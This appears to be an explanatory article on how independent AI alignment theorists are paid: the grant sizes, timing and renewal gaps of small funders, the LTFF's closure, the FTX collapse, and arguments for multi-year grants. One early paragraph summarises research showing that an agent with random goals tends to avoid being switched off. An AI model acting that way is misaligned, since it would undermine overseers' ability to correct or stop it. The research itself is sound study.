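# Independent alignment theorists on short grants from small funders

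## Independent alignment theory and who pays for it

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what their makers or users intend. Much alignment research consists of experiments on existing models, but alignment theorists use definitions, proofs and conceptual argument. Some of these theorists are independent, meaning they have no employer, and work alone on grants of a year or less from small funds.

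People in the field disagree about how best to pay independent theorists. Some want grants of several years, because hard theory can take that long. Others defend short grants with the option of applying again, which let a funder stop paying for work that is going nowhere. Still others would rather organisations employed theorists on salaries. In 2026 Resolution, a nonprofit that works on alignment theory, received $160 million, more than four times what the Long-Term Future Fund, for years an obvious place for an individual to apply, gave away in its whole existence.

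The argument is hard to settle because a funding rule can change who applies or stays (a selection effect) or what a given researcher does (a treatment effect). If theorists on one-year grants choose safe problems, the short grants may have made them cautious, or may have driven bolder theorists into other jobs. There is hardly any direct data on these researchers, so both sides rely on testimony, studies of other sciences and arithmetic.

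### A question in alignment theory

In 2020 the Long-Term Future Fund paid Alexander Turner $30,000 to study when and why proposed AI designs seek power over their environment. In a toy example of the problem, an agent can go left, where the only end state is being switched off, or right, where it can choose among three other end states. The agent's values are unknown, so each of the four end states is assigned a value drawn independently at random from the same continuous range. Each is then equally likely to have the highest value, so an agent that always heads for the end state it values most will go right with probability 3/4. With 99 end states on the right, the probability rises to 99/100.

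The agent in this calculation avoids the off switch because most possible goals are better served by staying on, not because it has been given a wish to survive. The theorist's work is to find out how far the result applies, since training does not draw an AI system's goals at random and real systems do not plan perfectly. Turner's theorems extend the counting argument to a general class of decision problems, and their reception shows a hazard of the method. Oliver Habryka, the fund manager who evaluated Turner's grants, wrote in the payout report by Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (April 2023) that the formal presentation had led people to overestimate the strength of the results, and that Turner seemed to regret this too.

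Agent foundations is the branch of alignment theory that studies mathematically what an agent is and when it can be trusted. It includes Vanessa Kosoy's "learning-theoretic agenda", an attempt to build a mathematical theory of agents that learn. The fund gave Kosoy $100,000 to cover half of a two-year stipend, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, paid the other half. Habryka approved the grant without having engaged much with the central work. It was technically dense, and he had found nobody else who could explain it to him fairly simply, so he relied on positive references and on Kosoy's contributions to other discussions online.

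Funders call this a problem of legibility, meaning how easily they can see that research is good or promising. Outsiders can usually tell when an experiment has failed, but they can't easily tell whether an unfinished theory is about to succeed.

### Working without an employer

Independent researchers set their own research agendas and live on grants or savings. They are usually self-employed in legal terms. They have no supervisor and must cover the health insurance, payroll taxes and paperwork that an employer would otherwise handle. Grants normally come as stipends, which pay living costs for a fixed period without an employment contract. To continue after a stipend ends, a researcher must apply for a further grant, called a renewal. A researcher's runway is how long they can keep working on the money they already have.

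Turner's grants show how a funder can view such a career, though he was not independent throughout. After the $30,000 grant in 2020, the fund gave him another $30,000 in 2021 and $31,500 in 2022 to top up a research fellowship at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. In 2023 it approved $220,000 for a full year's work. By then Turner had moved towards "shard theory", an account of how training forms an AI system's values, and towards studying the internals of trained models. Habryka had been unexcited by both the power-seeking work and shard theory, but he still counted the grants among the fund's best of recent years. He wanted to reward Turner for producing more insight than Habryka had expected from a direction he thought fruitless.

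Lack of supervision also worries funders. When Habryka explained how he set stipends, he mentioned the risk that people will ask for grants because they expect little oversight and think they can get by without much legible progress. An employer can check on a researcher every week, but a fund that makes hundreds of grants mostly sees an application, a few references and, some months later, any published work.

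### How the small funders pay a person

Small funders make grants of roughly $10,000 to $300,000, often to individuals. Until 2026, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was one of the main small funders for independent theorists. It belonged to EA Funds, a grantmaking programme that is now part of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity. Anyone could apply at any time without an introduction, and the fund could pay individuals directly.

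EA Funds counted more than 820 LTFF grants from 2017 to the fund's closure in August 2026, worth just under $35 million in total, which works out to a mean of about $43,000. The total includes conferences, forecasting software, policy work and training programmes, so the amount for alignment theory must be much smaller.

The most complete account of the fund's work covers the sixteen months from 1 January 2022 to 30 April 2023. Bergal and colleagues reported that the fund paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants, a mean of about $37,000. These were about two in five of all the grants the LTFF ever made. The managers accepted 37.4% of applications, or 50.0% excluding those they rejected without a full evaluation, and the median response time was 29 days. Fifty-two grantees, who together received $1.41 million, asked the fund not to report on their grants publicly, which is one reason outsiders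 cannot tell exactly whom it supported.

The fund's own finances were also insecure. Applications rose from 35 a month in the second half of 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023, while money for projects of this kind was shrinking. At the end of 2022 the managers raised their standard for grants. By their own ratings, they would have refused 28% of the grants they had made earlier that year under the new standard. By July 2023 the LTFF held $992,870 in reserve and was spending about $1 million a month, and the managers had put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that met the new standard. A theorist whose stipend ran out that summer faced a funder with about a month of reserves, however good their work was. Open Philanthropy, a much larger foundation now called Coefficient Giving, had supplied about 45% of the LTFF's funding in 2022, and the managers were trying to depend on it less.

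The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is a larger funder that organises the giving of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. In its S-Process, each evaluator (a "Recommender") states how much good the next dollar would do for each application, and how quickly that value falls as the grant grows. Tallinn does the same for the Recommenders, in effect stating how much he wants to defer to each. Software calculates grants from these inputs, and Tallinn can make final adjustments. The 2025 round recommended $34.33 million, according to the *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. Most of it went to organisations, several of which received more than $1 million.

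An individual cannot simply receive SFF money. Under the rules for 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund requires a nonprofit applicant either to have charity status or to work under a charity that has it. Theorists therefore need a fiscal sponsor, a charity that receives and administers a grant for a person or project without charitable status. The funder pays the sponsor, and the sponsor pays the researcher, usually after taking a percentage. Five of the 2025 recommendations went to people or small groups in alignment theory, and each of them passed through at least one charity:

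| Recipient | Recommended | Of which paid early | Receiving charity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenstat Research Program | $593,000 | $20,000 | MIRI and Ashgro, half each |
| John Wentworth | $258,000 | $200,000 | Lightcone Infrastructure |
| David Lorell | $230,000 | $130,000 | Lightcone Infrastructure |
| James Payor | $202,000 | $210,000 | Good Forever Foundation |
| Computational Rational Agents Laboratory | $140,000 | $50,000 | Ashgro |

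The five grants total $1.42 million, about 4% of the round. They are far larger than the LTFF's mean grant, and the one to Eisenstat's programme is well beyond what small funders usually pay. The early payments are "Speculation Grants", which individual grantors can approve ahead of the main decision. Most recipients get the money within a month of approval, whereas a full round takes six to eight months. Payor's early payment was larger than the final recommendation. Wentworth's made up more than three quarters of the total grant, so in practice one or more grantors had settled most of it before the Recommenders finished.

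Manifund, a small American charity, can pay individuals directly, and its grants are much smaller. It gives chosen experts ("regrantors") a budget to spend at their own discretion. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* counts 331 grants by 22 regrantors, worth $5.1 million in total, an average of about $15,000 each. They range from $50 towards a sleep experiment to $200,000 for a research group, and many pay for a few months of one person's time. Little of the money goes to alignment theory. In November 2025 one regrantor, Thomas Larsen, gave $40,000 to a project called "Synthesizing Standalone World-Models". A project on acausal interactions (dealings between agents that cannot affect each other but can reason about each other) received $80,000 from three regrantors in four payments between June 2025 and January 2026. The grants are attractive because they are quick and informal, but a researcher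 may need money from several regrantors, each deciding alone, to cover a year's living costs.

### The changes of 2026

In August 2026 the LTFF's managers announced that they were stepping down and closing the fund. Caleb Parikh, who led it, gave their reasons in EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. Few other funders made grants in AI safety when the fund began in 2017, but by 2026 several ran large programmes for technical research and career changes. The managers also had other work that they thought was more valuable, and Parikh doubted that full-time grantmaking suits people who need deep views of a field, because it leaves little time for contact with the technical work.

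Parikh's remaining reason bears directly on independent theorists. CEA could easily make most LTFF grants, but many of those that most excited Parikh created the most legal risk for it, and Parikh's first example was grants to individuals rather than organisations. A charity may spend money only for charitable purposes. Another charity that receives a grant shares that duty, but a charity that pays an individual to do theory has to establish for itself that the work qualifies. Such grants took disproportionate time, and Parikh came to shape what the fund would consider around CEA's operations. Parikh called this a reasonable trade-off for CEA but did not want to keep making it, and did not rank this reason against the others. The burden of funding individuals evidently helped wear out the people who ran the LTFF, though it would be too strong to conclude that it closed the fund.

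The managers had about $3.7 million left. They set aside about $2.8 million for existing applicants and similar projects, mainly through a new platform called Lightcone Commons. They used the remaining $0.9 million or so to seed a successor inside EA Funds, the Transformative AI Fund. If applicants had allowed the LTFF to share their files, the managers passed them to Lightcone Commons, so those applicants did not need to start again. The managers could also pass promising files to the successor.

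The Transformative AI Fund has a full-time head, Lowe Lundin, whereas the LTFF relied on people who spent most of their time on other work. It accepts applications from individuals at any time. Grants typically fall between $10,000 and $150,000 and rarely exceed $300,000, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*. On paper, it offers independent theorists much of what the LTFF did, but it has less money. EA Funds put the starting balance at about $1 million, enough for about 23 grants of the LTFF's mean size, or about six weeks of the LTFF's spending in 2022 and early 2023. Lundin is raising more.

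The new fund's purpose may also suit theorists less well than its rules do. Lundin argues that money for AI safety is about to grow enormously, that the field has too few organisations to absorb it, and that small early cheques help founders to start them. Someone who wants a fourth year of funding to finish a theory of learning agents is neither a founder nor at an early stage. The fund may well support such people anyway, since EA Funds and CEA say they are working to reduce the legal difficulty with funding individuals. Lundin has promised quarterly reports, the first before the end of 2026, and asks donors to judge the fund by them. Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds* page, a guide for donors, lists the fund as launched in August 2026 and not yet evaluated.

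Lightcone Commons is the larger newcomer. Habryka built it at Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs the discussion site LessWrong, using the software behind the S-Process. It serves many donors rather than one, and they can rank projects themselves or defer to evaluators. When two donors want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets. If one is giving away $2 million and the other $1 million, they pay $60,000 and $30,000 of a theorist's $90,000 stipend. For the first round, Lightcone Commons expected $15 million to $25 million, including $10 million from Tallinn (on condition that others matched it), about $5 million from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and about $2 million from the LTFF. Funders pay a further 5% in fees, two fifths of which goes to evaluators.

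The platform makes it easier for a person without a charity to get funding. An applicant answers four questions about the work, the use of the money, the people and the logistics. Staff then decide whether the work counts as charitable and, if it does, provide fiscal sponsorship themselves, as Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding* explains. If it does not, the applicant can still receive money from funders who are free to make non-charitable grants. Lightcone Infrastructure's *Launching Lightspeed Grants*, the call for an earlier programme, offered individuals a similar service through an outside sponsor, Hack Club Bank. Some countries remain hard to pay into, and Habryka has found it nearly impossible to send money to Russia or India.

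Lightcone Commons plans further rounds every three months, with a deadline two months before each decision, so an applicant who just misses one waits about five months. Donors can shorten the wait by giving trusted people a budget for immediate grants. If such a grantor pays a theorist $10,000 and the next round awards the same project $50,000, the first $10,000 of the award goes back to the grantor's budget. By mid-November 2026 Lightcone Commons had decided its first round and published a report on the results. No grantee has yet finished a grant from the platform and asked for another, so it is unknown whether the platform will renew theorists' grants as the LTFF renewed Turner's.

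An independent theorist at the end of 2026 has more places to apply for money than in 2017, but the same people are often involved in several of them. Tallinn funds the SFF's rounds and is the largest named donor to the first round of Lightcone Commons. Habryka and Parikh, who used to decide LTFF grants, are evaluators for Lightcone Commons, and Parikh also advises the Transformative AI Fund. This helps theory, because people who know the work can judge what a generalist could not. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, which has a long history in agent foundations, are also evaluators for Lightcone Commons.

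The drawback is that one unfavourable opinion can hurt an applicant at several funds, and a favourable one may come from a friend. A reader of the LTFF's closing announcement objected that many recipients in such a small field would be friends or former colleagues of the people giving the money, and that waiving fees would not fix this. The SFF's 2025 round provides a small test of this concern. Soares and MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, were Recommenders on its main track, and MIRI received a recommendation of $1.607 million. Only $46,000 of that came from the main track, and Recommenders on another track put forward the rest.

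## Pay, timing and gaps on a one-year grant

A theorist who gets a grant has to live on it and apply for another before it runs out. John Wentworth, one of the theorists in the SFF's 2025 round, described this process for newcomers in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021), when he had been living on grants for about two years. Each application took him about a day to write, and he usually got a decision in about a month.

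Wentworth's application was quick because he had already made most of his case in public. He summarised a rule of thumb from Habryka that applicants for alignment grants usually needed one of three things: an application that clearly showed an understanding of the problem and an honest strategy, which was rare; a reference from someone the fund managers trusted; or public writing that showed the same understanding. Newcomers mostly had to rely on the writing. Wentworth advised them to put examples before the general argument, because even readers with technical training often skip dense mathematics. He warned that his advice was speculative and nobody at the fund had endorsed it.

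### How a fund sets the sum

According to an LTFF guest manager, a temporary evaluator, the fund often offered people trying out alignment research about six months of pay at 70% of what they could earn in industry, and it could extend the support if the work went well. The discount was meant to prevent grift, since someone who cares only about money would do better to keep an industry job. It can only deter people who could get the industry salary, though, and a fund that has to guess that salary from an application may guess wrong.

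The managers adjusted the 70% case by case. They would probably offer less than 70% to someone who could earn $300,000, and might offer the full amount or more to someone who could earn only $50,000. They also considered the cost of living, whether the person had a family, and the quality of the research. A grantee whose first six months went well could hope for more time, but usually at the same 70%.

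Rates varied widely among the public grants from 2021. *December 2021*, a payout report by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, lists $50,000 for six months of Wentworth's research, or $100,000 a year. If that were 70% of an industry salary, the salary would be about $143,000. An anonymous researcher with a strong record in alignment got $90,000 for six months, or $180,000 a year, which on the same basis would match a salary of about $257,000. An apprentice of Wentworth's received $45,000 for nine months, or $60,000 a year.

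Adam Shimi, a computer scientist trying to define mathematically what it means for a system to pursue a goal, also received $60,000 for a year. When Shimi was short of money later in 2021, the fund added $17,355, a 29% increase. Applicants partly cause these shortfalls. Wentworth wrote in 2023 that grantmakers consistently told him most people asked for too little.

A full year was also harder to get than six months. In *May 2021* (2021), the Long-Term Future Fund payout report covering Shimi's first grant, fund manager Adam Gleave wrote that he set a fairly high bar for long-term independent research because it is hard to be productive alone. He made the grant because Shimi had a doctorate, talked for about an hour a week with a researcher at MIRI, and wanted to join an organisation eventually.

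### What the stipend is worth

A $105,000 stipend is not equivalent to a $105,000 salary. The calculation below uses assumed costs to illustrate the difference for an American theorist who leaves a $150,000 job for a one-year grant at 70% of that salary.

If the stipend counts as self-employment income, the theorist pays both the employer's and the employee's share of Social Security and Medicare contributions. These are 15.3% of 92.35% of the income, or about $14,800. If health insurance costs another $8,000, about $82,200 remains before income tax. In the old job, where the employer paid for insurance, the theorist kept about $138,500 after contributions. After contributions and insurance, the grant therefore leaves the theorist with about 59% of what the old job did, rather than 70%.

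The stipend also has to cover time when no research gets done. Five weeks of holidays and two weeks for accounts, tax returns and grant applications leave 45 weeks for research. Six weeks of illness would use up more than a tenth of the grant without moving its end date, whereas an employee may get sick pay and can usually return to the same job. If two months then pass before the next grant starts, the $82,200 has to last fourteen months. That is about $70,400 a year, roughly half of what the old job left after contributions.

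Wentworth thought that a postgraduate or adjunct professor who could do good alignment research would probably earn more on grants than in academia. Theorists who never had a $150,000 job to give up may find the pay generous and struggle more with interruptions in funding.

### When the renewal application must go in

Suppose the theorist's grant comes from the first round of Lightcone Commons and runs from 1 December 2026 to 30 November 2027. The deadline for that round was 22 August 2026. Lightcone Commons planned to announce its recommendations around 22 October and told applicants to expect money within a month after that. If later rounds follow at exact three-month intervals, 22 August 2027 is the last deadline the theorist can meet and still receive new money before the grant ends.

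This is less than nine months into the grant, so if writing up takes a month, the theorist has under eight months of research to describe. The results may be a partial theorem, a definition with worked examples, or a clear account of why an approach failed. Evaluators also need time to read the results, and the theorist's references have to understand them well enough to vouch for them.

A refusal around 22 October would leave less than six weeks of pay. A more cautious theorist could apply by the May deadline and get an answer in July, with four months of money left, but would have less than six months of work to show. A theorist who waits until the November deadline would have almost a full year of work to show, but the answer would come around 22 January 2028 and the money perhaps a month later, twelve weeks after the stipend ended.

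The LTFF's median response time was 29 days, close to Wentworth's one month, but its mean over its whole history was 54 days because a few applicants waited very long. Lightcone Commons puts the average for charitable grants at six months or more, and a full SFF round takes six to eight months. The table shows how these differences affect the theorist, assuming that money arrives a month after the answer and that living costs are $5,000 a month.

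| Time until the answer | Latest date to apply without a gap | Months of the grant gone by then | Money arrives if the theorist applies on 31 August 2027 | Months without pay | Savings needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 30 September 2027 | 10 | 31 October 2027 | 0 | $0 |
| Three months | 31 July 2027 | 8 | 31 December 2027 | 1 | $5,000 |
| Six months | 30 April 2027 | 5 | 31 March 2028 | 4 | $20,000 |

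These figures assume the application succeeds. If a funder takes three months and then says no, the theorist learns this on the last day of the stipend. A second application to a funder that also takes three months would bring money at the end of March 2028, after a four-month gap that used up $20,000 of savings. If both funders took six months, the gap would be ten months and cost $50,000. Theorists can reduce the risk by applying to several funders at once, but the same evaluators often advise more than one funder.

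Applying to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), whose grants to theorists have been among the largest, takes the most planning. The *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* set the deadline at 22 April 2026. If the 2027 deadline falls on the same date, the theorist in the example would have to apply before the end of the grant's fifth month, with very little work to show.

Funders also change their schedules while applicants are waiting. The Long-Term Future Fund went back to fixed rounds in early 2025. Applications were due by 15 February, and the managers promised to answer by 31 March and pay out most of the money by 30 April. They expected to defer most of the promising applications already queued to the new round. Urgent cases could use a fast track with a substantially higher bar. For a time the fund's form also required every grant to end by 31 August 2025, so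 a theorist who received money at the end of April could plan for four months at most.

The funders that remain are trying to shorten the wait. Lightcone Commons wants most successful applicants in future rounds to get at least part of their money within one or two weeks, through the grantors who can pay out immediately. It limited such payments in the first round. At the Transformative AI Fund, Lundin has made quick answers a priority but has not yet promised a response time, and EA Funds told applicants to expect slower replies during the first few months. Lundin also acknowledged that applicants who cannot get money in time may choose a doctorate or a secure job instead.

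### Two careers

Wentworth left a job as a data scientist in late 2018 and got his first grant in late 2019. In between, he tried several things before settling on alignment. He thought someone with his background who knew from the start what they wanted would need only a few months. His advantages included a broad technical education, and he had been writing about the subject online before he resigned. Even so, a year without a grant costs $60,000 at $5,000 a month, which has to come from savings or other work.

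In 2021, aged 29, he expected to make about $90,000. The LTFF's 2021 payout reports list two grants to him. One was $35,000 to develop tools for testing his "natural abstraction hypothesis", the idea that very different minds would come to use the same high-level concepts. Four of the fund's six managers gave that grant the highest possible score. The other was the $50,000 for six months of general research, which the managers passed to a private donor because they thought such open-ended work might include things a charity could not pay for. The two grants add up to $85,000, close to the figure he gave, but the six months may have run into 2022, and he may have had other income.

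*I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020) describes Richard Möhn's four years of trying to enter the field, during part of which he worked part-time. Möhn had a bachelor's degree in computer science and lived in Kagoshima, in southern Japan, far from other alignment researchers. Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, funded him for nine months between January 2019 and January 2020. Möhn budgeted $5,000 a month, or $45,000 in total. Out of this he had to pay his own social insurance and save for periods without funding, and he took time off research to do his accounts and taxes.

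When the money ended, Möhn applied to the LTFF and to the EA Foundation Fund, and both turned him down. AI Safety Camp, a programme in which small teams work on research projects, had accepted him for its 2020 session in Toronto and chosen his proposal for one of its teams. He couldn't find the money to support himself from March to May, about $15,000 on his usual budget. On 12 March 2020, about two months after his funding ended, he announced that he was leaving the field to look for work in software.

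Möhn attributed this to his own work and choices rather than to short funding. He thought his results had not been obviously good enough for Christiano to continue and that he had not built relationships with people who could have recommended him. He believed he should have studied machine learning properly before trying to produce results, and should have stayed in one area instead of jumping between projects. He also admitted to wasting time until late 2019. His funded work was mostly software and experiments, so his case provides little evidence about whether nine months is long enough to develop a theory.

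Möhn's account shows how a first grant can end before a newcomer has anything a second funder would pay for. He spent part of his nine months learning the basics, and the funders judged him on what he had produced by the end. Wentworth spent an unfunded year finding his direction, and after that his grants paid for work he already knew how to explain. Two cases can't show how common either path is, and both people wrote publicly about their careers, which many others in their position never do.

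### When the funder itself runs out

A grantee can lose promised money through no fault of their own. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, a new and very large donor, was paying for much of the field's growth. It was a philanthropic arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, which collapsed that November. According to Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022), the fund's team resigned on 10 November and wrote in an open letter that the fund would probably be unable to honour many grants it had promised.

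People with a promised grant lost income they had planned on, and some may have turned down other offers. People who had already been paid risked having to return the money. After a bankruptcy, administrators can try to recover payments the failed company made before it collapsed (a "clawback"), and FTX's administrators did demand money back from recipients. Some organisations stopped spending what they had received in case they had to return it, which a theorist who had already spent a stipend on a year's rent could not easily do.

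The collapse also hurt researchers who had never received money from FTX. Other funders covered some of FTX's broken promises, and the LTFF had more applications to evaluate and less money to give. One of its managers was overwhelmed with work on the aftermath. The fund became less reliable at answering applicants when late answers did the most damage.

Wentworth described the resulting shortage in *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* (July 2023). For years grantmakers had told him that they lacked good projects, not money, and in his 2021 guide he had used the main funder's complaints about this to recruit people. Now he was hearing that the situation had reversed within a month or two. Lightspeed Grants had received far more promising applications than it could fund, and the LTFF, which was funding his own work at the time, could no longer afford every grant it wanted to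 make. He suggested that applicants ask for less. He acknowledged that his information was word of mouth, but the LTFF's thin reserves that month support his account.

Several people who replied to Wentworth thought the shortage had begun when FTX collapsed. The LTFF's decision to raise its standard at the end of 2022 supports their earlier date. One of those who replied argued that FTX's generous grants had made the shortage worse by encouraging many people to start projects or enter the field, and that these people were now all applying to the remaining funders.

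People also disagreed about whether the field was short of money or of grantmakers. Staff at Open Philanthropy had reportedly said that they had too few qualified grantmakers to spend faster. But one reader pointed out that Open Philanthropy had publicly raised its funding standard after the collapse, citing the smaller total supply of money. Either shortage put individuals at a disadvantage. By one reader's count, Open Philanthropy's median AI safety grant in 2022 was $239,000 and the LTFF's was $19,000. Small grants still take a fair amount of time to evaluate, so when grantmakers are scarce, they can move more money by funding organisations. When money is scarce, the small funds that support individuals have less to start with.

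### How long money stayed short

The shortage lasted at least until early 2025. In August and November 2023, and again some months later, managers of the Long-Term Future Fund published disguised examples of grants they had narrowly accepted or refused, to show donors what more money would buy. The last list included a six-month stipend for someone to continue independent AI safety research. When the managers announced the 2025 round, they said that good projects had become more numerous over the past year, while money for many of them had become substantially scarcer and less flexible. A theorist who started on a one-year grant in mid-2022 would therefore have needed at least two renewals during the shortage.

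More money is available at the end of 2026, but it is too early to say how much will reach individual theorists. Lightcone Commons hopes to distribute about as much every three months as it expected to distribute in its first round. EA Funds cites an estimate by the writer Nan Ransohoff that wealth from AI companies could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to philanthropy, with much of the early money going to AI. Stan (2026) reported in September, in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, that the next wave, about $40 billion a year, depended on two companies' stock market listings. Anthropic has since gone public.

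This money could also disappear quickly. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One respondent passed on an estimate of 10% from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and would have guessed higher if anything. Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz, the two largest named donors to Lightcone Commons' first round, also have much of their wealth tied to AI. If so, a fall in AI companies' value would hit new and established donors at the same time, and applying to several funds would protect a theorist less than it seems to. Another respondent thought that AI safety funding might matter much less after such a crash. Though that may be true of the field as a whole, a theorist whose stipend was about to end would still need several months of savings or another job.

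## The case for paying theorists several years at a time

In 2023 Ryan Carey, who has used causal models to study AI systems' incentives, proposed on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site that many of the field's grantees and grantmakers read, that funders make grants of two to five years. He wrote that individuals and organisations with strong records were still applying for a year of funding at a time, because funders had refused them longer grants or because they expected a refusal. Grants of about twelve months seemed normal to him, even for very capable individuals.

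Carey expected longer grants to spare applicants and evaluators some work and to let grantees plan further ahead. His main argument was that they provide security, which people value more as they get older, especially if they are trying to raise children. He suspected that grantmakers overlook this because most of them have permanent jobs with stable employers.

For an established theorist, the paperwork is a minor burden. Wentworth needed about a day per application, so four renewals over five years would take him about four days. Deadlines and the risk of refusal are bigger burdens. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that decisions and payments are slow, so a person on a one-year grant needs results to show after about six months.

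### What security costs a funder

Carey thought a stable income might often cost funders less than higher salaries and better offices. Some people have applied for years without a refusal and would probably return any money they didn't need.

Suppose a funder pays a theorist $100,000 a year and has a 95% chance of renewing the grant each year. Over three years it expects to spend $100,000 + $95,000 + $90,250, or $285,250. A three-year grant costs $300,000, so committing in advance adds $14,750 to the expected cost, about as much as a 5% pay rise. If the chance of renewal is only 80%, committing adds $56,000. The extra money pays for work the funder would otherwise have declined to support, so it is wasted only if declining would have been right.

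The promise therefore costs least for people the funder would almost certainly keep paying, and Carey limited his proposal in the same way. He accepted single-year grants for people early in their careers, who change projects more often and on average need less security, but he found them hard to justify for people with significant track records.

One reader replied that job security makes people less productive and ties up money that could go to better newcomers. S.E. Montgomery, who had lived on grants, answered that short grants also deter good applicants, because capable people with children, relatives to support or large mortgages may never apply. Insecurity was a major reason Montgomery stopped relying on grants, and other grantees often complained of it too. If Montgomery is right, funders can't easily detect this selection effect, because the people they lose don't apply.

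Another participant compared a one-year grant with an American job that the employer can end with two weeks' notice. Legally the grant gives about fifty more weeks of security, but many people prefer the job because they expect it to continue. Carey added that employees usually get angry when they have to reapply for their own jobs, because it suggests the employer may want to get rid of them.

A safety researcher who posts as porby said they could tolerate a very uncertain income more than six months ahead, given enough warning to prepare. But porby misread the funding situation, applied late and was refused, and had to stop safety research for a time. Another independent researcher thought it was quite easy to get a first grant, but saw no plan for the years after it except a job at a large lab. This researcher thought someone could perhaps win a grant every year for ten years, but found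 the prospect stressful and wasn't sure anyone could do it.

The same researcher thought that funders of single projects wrongly assume a person can leave a career for a year, do the work and go back. A newcomer may need a year of study before starting, and two years away may end the previous career. These views come from people who would gain from longer grants, but they do show that some researchers have stopped or left for reasons other than the quality of their ideas.

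### Why renewals might make theory shallower

One argument for longer grants is that they allow deeper work. A funder can pay only for work whose promise it can see, so a theorist who needs a renewal has a reason to choose problems that will show progress by the next application, even if a slower problem matters more. On a one-year grant from Lightcone Commons, that means showing progress in about eight months. If the theorist chooses the problem that is easier to explain, the field loses the difference in value, and nobody can measure the loss because nobody did the other work.

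A commenter who posts as rime put this trade-off into a small model in reply to Carey. Each project a theorist could take up has one rank for value and another for how easily the theorist could explain it to a funder. If the two rankings are independent, the share of projects in the top fraction p of both is p². With 1,000 possible projects and p equal to one tenth, 100 projects are in the top tenth for value, but only 10 of them are also in the top tenth for ease of explanation. A theorist who needs both must give up 90 of the 100 most valuable projects.

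The result depends heavily on value and ease of explanation being independent. If the two rankings were identical, the 100 best projects would also be the 100 easiest to explain, and the theorist would lose nothing. If both instead follow bell curves with a correlation of +0.5, about 32 of the 1,000 projects are in the top tenth for both. With a correlation of −0.5, the expected number is less than one.

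Rime called the real correlation between how easy a project is to explain and how valuable it is an open question, but gave a reason it might sometimes be negative. Work that is easy to explain to funders is also more likely to attract people seeking a profit, so the valuable projects that still need a charitable grant may be hard to explain.

Wentworth's experience suggests the opposite. In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, he told applicants to answer two questions adapted from the mathematician Richard Hamming: what are the most important problems in the field, and how are you going to solve them? He guessed that a large majority of people who could answer clearly got paid. If he was right, choosing a good problem and being able to explain it often go together, though neither he nor rime had data on projects that people abandoned or never proposed.

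How well a theorist must explain a project also depends on how much money funders have. In a reply to a reader of his guide, Wentworth described a conversation with Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who evaluated grant applications. They expected to rank applications very differently but to agree on most of those that deserved funding. Money was then plentiful enough for a funder to back projects whose premises it thought probably wrong but still plausible. In rime's model, such a funder might accept anything in the top half for ease of explanation, which would leave the theorist 50 of the 100 best projects rather than 10. By July 2023, when Wentworth reported in *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* that funders were turning away promising work, theorists presumably had fewer projects to choose from.

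### Paying the person instead of the project

A theorist applying for a three-year grant still has to make a case to the funder, but only once, and can then follow a problem for three years without explaining each change of direction. Rime wanted to go further and give motivated people a basic income for several years. Recipients would no longer have to compromise between what they could justify to a funder and what they thought most useful.

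Rime also doubted that funders can always recognise the best people. Evaluators often can't see that a much more competent person is acting better than they would, because seeing it would take nearly the same competence. The LTFF's grant to Kosoy shows both the problem and one way round it. The grant covered half of a two-year stipend, and Habryka approved it largely on references. A small funder can evidently support a theorist for more than a year without understanding the theory, at least when the theorist has a record and someone else shares the cost.

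Newcomers have no such record. In a separate discussion of alignment funding, one commenter disagreed with Carey's view that one-year grants suit them, and wanted funders to commit to at least two years of initial exploration with fewer required results. Established alignment researchers would each award a few of these places and judge newcomers by how their thinking developed over a year or more of light mentorship. The commenter objected to asking for a technical specification in advance, because the aim was to fund ideas that nobody could yet specify. But they also thought alignment was too hard for most of this to succeed, and would rather have spent the money on delaying advanced AI.

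A small funder could afford to pay a basic income to only a few people. At $5,000 a month, five years would cost $300,000 per person, which is about the most that the Transformative AI Fund normally expects to give. The fund's starting balance would support three recipients. The legal problem may be harder, because a charity has little to assess when it pays someone an income with no agreed work. Even Wentworth's six-month grant for general research had to come from a private donor. Long, unconditional support for individuals would probably have to come from donors who can make non-charitable gifts.

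The essay *From a grants economy to a gifts economy* similarly argues for giving more freely. It argues that grants reach people who already call themselves researchers, have written proposals and have done the work of looking fundable, and that donors should turn part of their grants into gifts to find people nobody yet knows about. Carey, by contrast, wanted longer grants for people with proven records. The two proposals would compete for the same money.

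### Why the field needs independent theorists

Wentworth argues for independence because, in his view, researchers lack answers to the main questions about agency and alignment, as well as agreed ways of framing them. Established researchers and organisations have already committed to particular approaches. A newcomer without those commitments can choose a different problem or bring tools from another subject. Wentworth drew on systems biology, economics, statistical mechanics and chaos theory.

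Wentworth compared the situation to the study of light before Newton, as described by the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. Writers on optics shared no basic beliefs, so each had to rebuild the subject from its foundations, and in their books they often argued with rival schools as much as they described nature. An alignment theorist is similarly free to choose methods but must spend a lot of effort explaining them. Wentworth thought this work was necessary for getting paid and also useful to the field, since a common framework might eventually form through shared ideas.

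This argument supports paying people outside organisations, but by itself it doesn't show that their grants should last several years. Wentworth was living on short grants when he recommended independent research, which he called an awesome job. The case for longer grants is an inference from how much theorists have to explain to funders. A researcher in an established field can tell a funder which known problem the next paper will address, but a theorist with a new framework may have to defend the framework itself at each renewal, perhaps to a different evaluator each time.

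### The arithmetic of renewals

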